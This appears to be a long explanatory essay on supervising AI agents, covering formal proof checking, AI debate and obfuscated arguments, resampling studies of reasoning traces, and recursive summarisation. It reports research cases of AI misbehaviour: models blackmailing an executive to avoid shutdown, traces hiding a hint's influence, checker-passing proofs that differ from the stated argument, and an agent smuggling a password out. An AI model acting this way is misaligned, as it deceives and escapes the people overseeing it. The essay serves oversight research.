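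According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority. Somebody has to read the manuscripts for those, and some are hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.

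### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one its writer meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean mistakenly writes "prime" for "odd". The new statement is also true and has a proof, so Lean would accept that proof, and the check would not reveal that the model had proved a different theorem.

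Other mistakes are harder to see. In another of their examples, a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution, then calculates with it. If the equation has a solution for every n, the definition refers to nothing and the calculation is meaningless. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it passes the check. A reader would have to know about this default value to notice the problem.

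Lean's reference manual recommends a procedure for checking proofs whose author might cheat, such as an unaligned AI. The user first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A program called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. The manual adds that the check is meaningful only if this statement is correct. A person therefore has to read the statement and any definitions it depends on, and decide whether it expresses what they wanted to know.

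Some theorems are easy to understand even when their proofs are too long to read. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The theorem itself, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, fits on one line. A reader who understands that line and trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof.

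It becomes much harder when people want to rely on a whole text. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon objected. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check the translations for accuracy.

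### A correct theorem with the wrong explanation

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof to go with it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found they do not match.

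One of the paper's intermediate results bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The corresponding result in Lean is weaker because it needs five, and it comes from a different calculation. Another intermediate result, a bound involving the pressure, has both a different formula and a different argument in Lean.

The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code certifies the theorem but not the proof in the paper, which people study to learn why the theorem is true.

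Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. The model writes a Lean version of its argument, runs the checker, and revises until the checker accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem ends the process, so a model whose original argument contains a mistake can succeed by finding a different proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the check had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

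They also prove that no program can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. The proof uses definitions constructed so that no program can always decide whether they make sense. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often translators will make mistakes on ordinary mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Meta cases are better evidence of that, and they suggest mistranslations are already common enough to matter.

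For someone supervising agents, this kind of mismatch resembles an unfaithful reasoning trace, because the certificate can establish whether the result is right without showing how the model got there.

People also can't use a certificate they can't see. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

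### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Most of a supervisor's questions can't be stated formally. Whether it was reasonable to open a particular file, for example, depends on the shop's rules, what the developer would have wanted and how much harm could follow. No program can check the answer the way Lean checks a proof, so somebody has to judge it. Researchers have looked for ways to make each judgement small.

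One proposal is factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought described in 2018. A person breaks a difficult task into subtasks. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains that a person can solve each subtask in a manageable time. Different people, or models standing in for them, can work on different subtasks without seeing the whole task.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether an agent stayed within its permissions during a run of 100,000 tokens. The supervisor could cut the transcript into a hundred pieces of 750 words, give each piece to a different person, and ask whether it contains a forbidden tool call. If they all correctly answer no, the agent made no forbidden call. The reading still takes 5.2 hours in total, but each person reads for only about three minutes.

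This works because a reader can judge most tool calls one at a time. It works less well if the danger lies in a combination of steps. An agent might read a password in piece 12 and send it to an outside address in piece 80, disguised as an ordinary reference number. Neither reader would see anything wrong. A hundred pieces make 4,950 pairs, and having readers compare them all would take far longer than reading the transcript once. The supervisor could instead ask each reader to list any secrets in their piece, then have someone search the other pieces for them. But the supervisor would first have to think of looking for secrets.

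### Two models dispute one branch at a time

Debate is a way to avoid judging every part of a long argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Given a question or a proposed action, the models take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

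Suppose an agent made six decisions with ten options each, so the search tree has a million possible endings. One model claims that no alternative would have been safer than what the agent did. A supervisor checking this claim without help would have to consider all million endings. In a debate, a second model has to name a safer alternative by choosing one option at each of the six steps, and the judge compares that single ending with the actual one. For the invoice agent, the second model might choose the branch where the agent asks the developer for a test database.

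Longer disputes work the same way. If a model supports its claim with ten others, its opponent picks the one that seems weakest. The first model defends that claim with ten more, and the opponent picks again. After six rounds they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check directly, one of a million the dispute could have reached. If the opponent was good at picking the weakest point and the statement still holds, the judge has some reason to believe the rest.

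A debater can try to escape a challenge by changing what it claims to have meant. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate with cross-examination that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what came later, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit. The overview also suggests letting debaters inspect each other's internal workings and show the judge any evidence of deception, which could help where the written reasoning leaves out what the model is doing.

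### What the complexity result means

Irving and colleagues compared debate with direct judging, in which a model gives an answer with one supporting argument and a person checks it. They used complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. They treated the judge as a polynomial procedure, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube.

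A judge of this kind who checks a single argument can handle the questions in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a certificate of manageable size, such as the completed grid of a sudoku. With debate, the same judge can handle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes questions with alternating moves, such as whether a player has a first move that, whatever the opponent replies, leaves a second move that wins. It also includes all of NP, and almost all computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

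The result assumes that both debaters play optimally, finding the best possible statement at every turn however much computing that takes, and that the judge decides the last small question correctly. In a debate about the Pythagorean triples, the side claiming that a valid split of the first 7,825 numbers exists would have to produce one. A perfect debater's failure to do so would settle the question and spare the judge a search that takes tens of thousands of processor hours, but an ordinary debater's failure would mean very little, because that debater may not have been able to do the search.

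Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy, but they also ran a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents competed to influence its answer by choosing which pixels it received. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not misrepresent a pixel, so the experiment tested selecting evidence more than arguing about it.

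### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with many plausible steps and a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the faulty step.

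For example, suppose a 617-digit number is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but no known method will find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. It splits that range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which. It has to pick a part to challenge, which is then split into ten again, so it would have to guess correctly about 308 times in a row to reach the divisor. If it guesses wrong once, the judge ends up testing a number that doesn't divide the original, and the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

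In this case the honest debater could win by showing the judge the quick test. In other subjects the debater may have a well-founded belief but no test to show. The judge cannot simply accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could raise the same objection to any long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees many steps, all plausible, and an opponent who cannot identify a faulty one.

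This undermines the inference from one path to the whole tree. That inference relied on the opponent to choose the weakest branch, and an opponent that does not know where the flaw is will usually choose a sound one.

### Protocols that limit the work

The original theory of debate allowed the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest debater may use exponentially many. Their results also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

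Suppose a careful person could answer a question by making a million small judgements, given enough time. One model writes down the outcome of each judgement, and another looks for a step that does not follow. The judge examines only the disputed step. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the honest model does roughly as much work as the original procedure requires, and the judge does very little.

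The guarantee holds only if such a procedure exists, it has a manageable number of steps that people could judge, and the honest model can carry it out. If the judgements are partly random, small shifts in them must also not change the final answer much. The guarantee does not cover a model that is right for reasons it cannot lay out in this form. In the example of the large number, dividing by every candidate is a procedure a person could check, but it would take far too long to carry out.

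The same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that smaller claim until the models reach a claim that a person can judge.

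The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding its flaw. When one of a hundred steps is wrong, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being correct. If the prover has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find it either, it can't show that any particular estimate is off. But if the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, these estimates give the whole argument only about a 37% probability of being correct, so the judge can decline to accept it.

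The same arithmetic applies to an honest prover with a correct argument of a hundred steps. The theorem therefore assumes that there are stable honest arguments, meaning ones whose conclusions hardly change when the estimates for their parts are slightly wrong. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence may meet this condition, but a long argument in which every step has to hold does not.

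Formal proofs are chains of this sort. Lean can handle 13 million lines because its checker almost never gets a step wrong. Length matters much more for people. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an error.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else would have to hold before a company could rely on debate. The sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The safety argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, because a model might win by hiding flaws. The sketch presents the whole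 argument as dependent on open research problems.

### Debates with people as judges

Several experiments have tested whether debate helps people find the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The debaters could quote from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

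These judges were in much the same position as a supervisor who has no time to read a transcript and must rely on quotations that two models choose. But the stories were several thousand words long, while a long transcript has 75,000, and a debater could often settle a point by quoting the right sentence. That makes it harder for an obfuscated argument to succeed than in a dispute over complicated software.

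How much debate helps also depends on people's existing opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about Covid-19. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about ten percentage points compared with a single AI adviser, and it helped those with mainstream views more than the sceptics.

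Judges may also respond to how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates wording from substance by fixing the accusation, evidence and conclusion of each turn in the debating model's instructions and letting only the style vary. If the verdict changes between two versions of a turn, the evidence cannot be the reason. The theory of debate assumes that the judge decides the last small question correctly, and a judge who can be swayed by style does not meet that assumption, however well the debaters have narrowed the dispute.

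### How much a short summary can distinguish

Unlike a debate, a summary usually reaches the supervisor without an opponent to challenge it. Its length also limits how many transcripts it can distinguish. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so there are only 2ᵏ possible summaries of k bits. If there are more than 2ᵏ possible transcripts, at least two must share a summary, and a reader cannot tell from it which of them describes what happened.

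Suppose that an agent made forty tool calls, and each was either authorised or not. There are 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. A summary of ten bits has 1,024 possible values, so on average more than a billion patterns share each one. How much this matters depends on what the supervisor asks:

| Question about the forty calls | Possible answers | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Was any call unauthorised? | 2 | 1 |
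| Which unauthorised call came first, if any? | 41 | 6 |
| Which calls were unauthorised? | about 1.1 trillion | 40 |

A very short summary can answer the first question perfectly, but a supervisor who then wants to know which call it was has to go back to the transcript. The writer has to know the reader's question beforehand or guess it. The summary of the invoice run, for example, was no help to someone asking about passwords.

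Ordinary summaries hold much more than ten bits. At about one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, 200 words hold roughly 1,000 bits, and a transcript of 75,000 words holds about 375,000. Many of the distinctions a summary loses are only differences of wording that no supervisor would miss. Because of the limit, a short summary must leave something out, but experiments are needed to find out whether it leaves out anything important.

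Companies can fit in more useful detail by varying the length of summaries. If nearly all runs are routine, a few words are enough for most of them, and the unusual ones can have a page each. A fixed length of one paragraph leaves out the most about unusual runs, where there is the most to report. Supervisors can also ask follow-up questions, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one ending among a million if each question can depend on the earlier answers.

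These answers can still be false, since "No unauthorised calls" takes up one bit whether it is right or wrong. If a summary reports an unauthorised call, it can quote the call, and the supervisor can check the quotation against the log. But no quotation can show that there were no such calls, so the supervisor must either have somebody check all forty or rely on a second model that had the whole transcript and a strong incentive to find a counterexample.

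## Experiments on which sentences of a trace decide the answer

If a few sentences in a trace decide the model's answer, a supervisor could read those and skip the rest. But supervisors can't reliably pick them out by eye, because a sentence can sound decisive without affecting the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to measure each sentence's effect.

### Cutting the trace and letting the model continue

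A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can continue the same unfinished trace in many ways. In resampling, a researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence, has the model write the rest a hundred times, and counts how often each final answer appears. The researcher then does the same from just after the sentence. If the counts differ a lot, the sentence had a large effect on the answer.

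Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran this kind of experiment on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They picked ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, since there is nothing to measure when the model always gives the same answer. For each problem they took one trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. The twenty traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

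One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially headed towards the answer 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero isn't counted, so the right answer is 19. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first.

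To put a figure on such changes, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let p′(a) be the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and p(a) the share with it. The sentence's importance is

Σ p′(a) × log(p′(a) / p(a)),

added up over all the answers. If two answers are equally common without the sentence and split 90 to 10 with it, the importance is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If they split 60 to 40, it is only 0.02.

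After the cut, the model often writes a sentence that means the same as the missing one, in which case comparing the two sets of answers reveals little. For the "without" set, the researchers therefore kept only continuations whose first sentence clearly differed in meaning from the missing one, as measured by a program that compares sentences numerically.

A language model also sorted the sentences into eight types. Sentences that set out a plan and those that expressed doubt or backtracked had the most influence on the answer. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences and recalled facts a fifth, but both mattered less. Once the reasoning model has decided what to calculate, the calculation usually follows.

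An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. It ranks calculations as most important instead, and it misses sentence 13 because a model interrupted there has not yet done the conversion. Unlike resampling, this method measures what the model can answer so far rather than the answer it is likely to reach if it continues.

### What attention patterns add

Resampling needs only the model's text, but Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model at attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. A model has many attention "heads", each of which can draw on different earlier tokens. Some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. The sixteen most concentrated heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation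 of 0.60, though the correlation was already 0.45 among randomly chosen heads.

In a third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

The three methods agree on the broad picture but only loosely on individual sentences. The correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, though the latter rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the figures for blocked attention substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is itself noisy. But a supervisor who used two of these methods to pick the ten sentences most worth reading could easily get two rather different lists. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that blocking attention shows how the range of possible next tokens changed,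 not the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote. It proposes a method that can combine several interventions in one causal model.

### When the stated reason is not the reason

A model can also bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look less important than it was. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by deleting the idea again each time it returned. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of deletions needed before its idea stops returning. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

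They applied this to a test in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at five o'clock. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their traces may include sentences about the importance of their own survival. A supervisor reading such a trace would naturally conclude that the motive was self-preservation.

In twenty blackmail traces from each of four models, sentences about survival were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model blackmailed. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly what a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54% would produce in a choice between two outcomes. Sentences about planning the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding and do not claim that the models had no drive to preserve themselves, since a motive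 could influence a model without depending on any particular sentence.

Sometimes the influence on an answer is spread across the trace, so a supervisor looking for the sentence where the model went wrong would not find one. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected forty traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first part of the trace, and let the model finish it a hundred times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

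Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has probably read more raw reasoning traces than almost anyone, most of them from OpenAI's models. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes models that weigh one possibility after another, go back, weigh eighteen more, and then announce that the answer is A. He can't tell why they picked it. He cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which the reasoning for a single attempt ran to about 100 million tokens. Models can summarise a trace that long, but he doubts they are good at noticing what is strange or subtle in it. According to the show notes, which put his view more strongly, no person, and increasingly no summarising model, can reliably reconstruct why a model did what it did at this scale. He still thinks supervisors would be far worse off without the traces.

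This is a practitioner's judgement, and the experiments support only part of it. They show that even in much shorter traces, a stated reason can have little to do with the answer, but also that patterns across many traces can reveal what a single trace doesn't. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different gender and ethnicity. The traces almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé and grouped similar sentences. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for instance, pushed the model towards rejection.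 The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect of its own, because earlier sentences had already determined the decision.

### What resampling costs

Continuations that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so a researcher needs only one set of a hundred continuations per sentence. A trace of 150 sentences therefore needs 15,000. Each replaces half the trace on average, so the model writes 7,500 times the length of the original. For a trace of 4,208 tokens, which a person could read in thirteen minutes, that is about 32 million tokens.

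The number of tokens needed grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more places to cut and more text to replace after each cut. An agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens would have about 3,400 sentences if their average length were the same, and resampling them all would take 17 billion tokens. Each continuation would also need its own copy of the files and programs as they stood at the cut. Macar and colleagues say that the amount of computation makes their method more suitable for later analysis than for live monitoring, and suggest concentrating on well-chosen places. Using fewer continuations would save tokens but make the estimates less precise, and even with a hundred, a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

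The alternative requiring the least computation would be to have another model read the trace and point to the sentences that matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems. They measured how much each step changed the probability of the final answer, using fifty continuations per step. They chose this measure over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not show whether a step moved the model towards or away from its final answer and can be inflated by shifts among irrelevant answers. They called a step consequential if it changed the final answer's probability by more than ten percentage points. In the smallest model's ordinary responses, about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was lower when the model reasoned at length.

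It is hard to tell from a step's wording how much it changes the probability. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not move. Later it wrote, in nearly the same words, that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A. That step raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, because the coordinates did contain a wrong sign. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed on one set of problems, and about a sixth on another.

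Judges that Du and colleagues trained for the task did better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps these judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. These figures come from problem sets the judges had trained on. The judges may have succeeded partly by picking steps near the end, where the small model often abruptly produced its wrong answer.

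Important steps are easier to identify from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, than from the text alone. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on these activations. The classifiers distinguished important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading only the text, managed 60% at most, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers used Gemini's ranking to strip a trace down to the steps the model needed, they were left with more steps than when they removed steps in random order. However, a supervisor can use activations only if the company that runs the model provides them.

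Another method that takes little compute shows where a reader might stop. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities a model gives to possible answers at the end of each step. They found that the model often settles on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

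Such methods also differ in how much they leave to read. Nikankin and colleagues kept between 18% and 31% of the steps leading up to the answer, while Du and colleagues found that about 2% were consequential. Much of the gap comes from their different definitions. Du and colleagues give a score of zero to a calculation that the model would have made anyway, because it doesn't change which answer the model is heading for, but the model may be unable to reach that answer if the calculation is deleted. If these proportions carried over to an agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens, reading 2% would take six minutes and reading a quarter would take 1.3 hours.

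### Training a model to mark its own trace

Developers can train a model to write traces that are easier to search. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, to insert fixed markers into their reasoning. One marker comes before the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Another signals that the model will keep reasoning, and a third that it has finished.

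To make the training examples, the researchers interrupted existing traces after every step, told the model that it was out of time, and recorded its answer. They inserted these answers into the traces only where the answer had changed, then trained the models on the edited traces. Accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 62.5% to 69.2% for one model and from 54.4% to 56.7% for the other.

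They then trained a monitor to decide when the reasoning could stop. One version received only the sequence of provisional answers and the number of lines between them. It still cut up to half of the wasted tokens, meaning those written after the right answer had appeared or in attempts that never reached it.

Judging safety was harder. The models had to cross a grid to reach certain objects without breaking a rule, such as staying away from lava. A monitor based on a language model could not reliably tell safe moves from unsafe ones, with or without the markers. A simple program with rules derived from the outcomes of earlier runs classified moves almost perfectly. Whenever the model settled on an unsafe move, the program substituted the last safe move the model had considered, or no move if there was none. More than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe move contained a safe one. With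 these substitutions, the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

The markers alone left the success rate at 46%, so the gain came from combining them with a program that could identify safe moves. Few companies could write such a program for an agent that edits software. The markers also show the model's planned action but not the reason for it. Cui and colleagues mainly tested tasks whose answers fit into a short phrase.

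### Training models to reason more briefly

Tokens cost money, which gives companies another reason to shorten traces. Some of the text is padding. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan at different lengths and found that the extra length made practically no difference to accuracy for models trained to reason.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) examine whether a shortened trace still contains what a supervisor needs. They trained three small models in three ways: by cutting off responses at a fixed limit, by setting a target length in the prompt, and by rewarding responses that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Because they used several target lengths, they ended up with fifteen trained versions.

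The first test measured how well the trace explains the model's decisions. Another model received a question, the answer and the trace, and had to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the trace provides. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, it has gained 12 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 30%. The original models scored between 30% and 38%, and eleven of the fifteen trained versions scored significantly lower.

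The main cause was usually that the trained models had become less consistent, not that text was missing, and no one can predict an erratic model's answers from its trace. Working from patients' records, one of the original models predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and ruled it out for 99% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes for about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones, though its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor. Other versions still did well after training, including one that wrote 65% less and scored slightly higher than before.

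The second test was whether a monitor reading the trace could tell that something improper had swayed the answer, such as the user's known opinions or a remark that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis. Monitors mostly kept this ability, except when training had shortened the traces drastically. A model can acknowledge such an influence in one sentence, which fits even in a short trace.

Other results on trace length are mixed. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening traces often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts or less reliable in other languages, depending on the method. But in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a small model became harder to monitor when its training allowed longer responses. This may not contradict OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long models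 reasoned when in use, while this experiment varied the length limit during training.

### Important to the answer or to the supervisor

All the measures of importance score a sentence by its effect on an outcome that somebody has to choose. If we resampled the invoice agent's trace and checked only whether the totals were correct, the sentence about opening the settings file would score zero, because the agent opened the file after it had fixed the totals. A supervisor who read only the top-scoring sentences would miss it.

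A researcher could instead count the continuations in which the agent connects to the live database, much as Macar and colleagues counted blackmail. The sentence might then score highly, but the supervisor would first have to think of checking for database connections. The method would still fail for the agent that ought to worry the shop most, one that connects to the database in all hundred continuations, whatever it has written before. No sentence would change that rate, so every sentence would score zero.

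Du and colleagues found something close to this when they gave a small model a hundred accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, along with a cue suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Without the cue, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with the cue. In most of the cued responses, then, even a sentence that mentioned the cue would not count as important by this measure, although a supervisor would want to see it.

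*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from the requirement that, if a harmful action needs reasoning, the trace must contain the incriminating part in a form the reader can follow. A sentence can meet this requirement without affecting the final result. A supervisor checking whether an agent was authorised to do what it did is therefore better served by a selection based on the shop's rules, such as every tool call that touches a password, than by one based on each sentence's effect on the result.

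Resampling is more useful once the supervisor has found a suspicious call and wants to know what led to it. The supervisor could sample a hundred continuations from just before the agent opened the settings file to see whether it nearly always opens the file at that point or did so by chance. This would require generating at most a hundred transcript lengths of text, compared with about 170,000 for resampling every sentence of a 100,000-token transcript.

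## Experiments on summaries and excerpts of agent transcripts

Resampling can help explain a suspicious tool call, but a supervisor who hasn't read the transcript first has to find out that it contains one. Reading a short text instead of the transcript could help. The agent or another model can write this text, or a program can select original passages and record where they came from. Researchers have tested all three approaches, beginning with summaries of novels.

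### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained it to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into pieces, and the model condensed each piece to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program then joined about a dozen of these summaries at a time, and the model summarised the result. A few rounds of this hierarchical summarisation produced a single summary, even for books of several hundred thousand words. The program also gave the model as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to help it follow the story.

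Human labellers trained the model by writing example summaries and, later, by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They compared each summary only with the text the model had just condensed, because having them read the whole book first would have cost more than fifty times as much per judgement. That text was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a series of the model's own summaries at higher levels. If those earlier summaries contained false statements, a labeller could approve a new summary that accurately repeated them.

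For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. They paid two labellers to read each book, write their own summaries, and rate the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the labellers' own.

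Summaries of whole books also scored lower than those from any single step of the process, because errors built up from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A labeller comparing a later summary with the one it was based on could not have noticed the mistake.

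The method can also lose important details, such as a clue in a mystery that looks trivial until the last chapter. If resentment between two characters builds through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary, the final summary may miss a main theme of the book. It may also include trivial details. A version of the model that had only learned to imitate people's summaries spent two sentences of its short summary of Barack Obama's memoir on a woman called Laura and her cancer. Even changing where the program cut a book changed the final summary considerably.

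Wu and colleagues also had a second model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the reference answers when it used the final summary, and 21.0 when it used the longer set of summaries one level down. An earlier system that retrieved passages from the original text scored 32.0. The two systems used different models to answer the questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and the researchers found that the quality of the answering model was a major limit on the score. But the difference between the two levels of summary shows that the last round of shortening removed information useful for answering the questions.

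### What survives three rounds

Suppose a model shortens a text tenfold at each of three levels. A million tokens, or ten long agent transcripts, become 100,000, then 10,000, then 1,000. A supervisor would need 52 hours to read the originals and about three minutes to read the result. If each level keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, the detail reaches the supervisor with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. For it to reach the supervisor with probability 0.9, each level would have to keep it with probability of about 0.965.

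A supervisor is less likely to see a danger that lies in a combination of steps. For example, the supervisor may need to know both that an agent read a password and that it later sent a message to an outside address. If each detail is kept or dropped independently of the other, the chance of seeing both is only 0.53.

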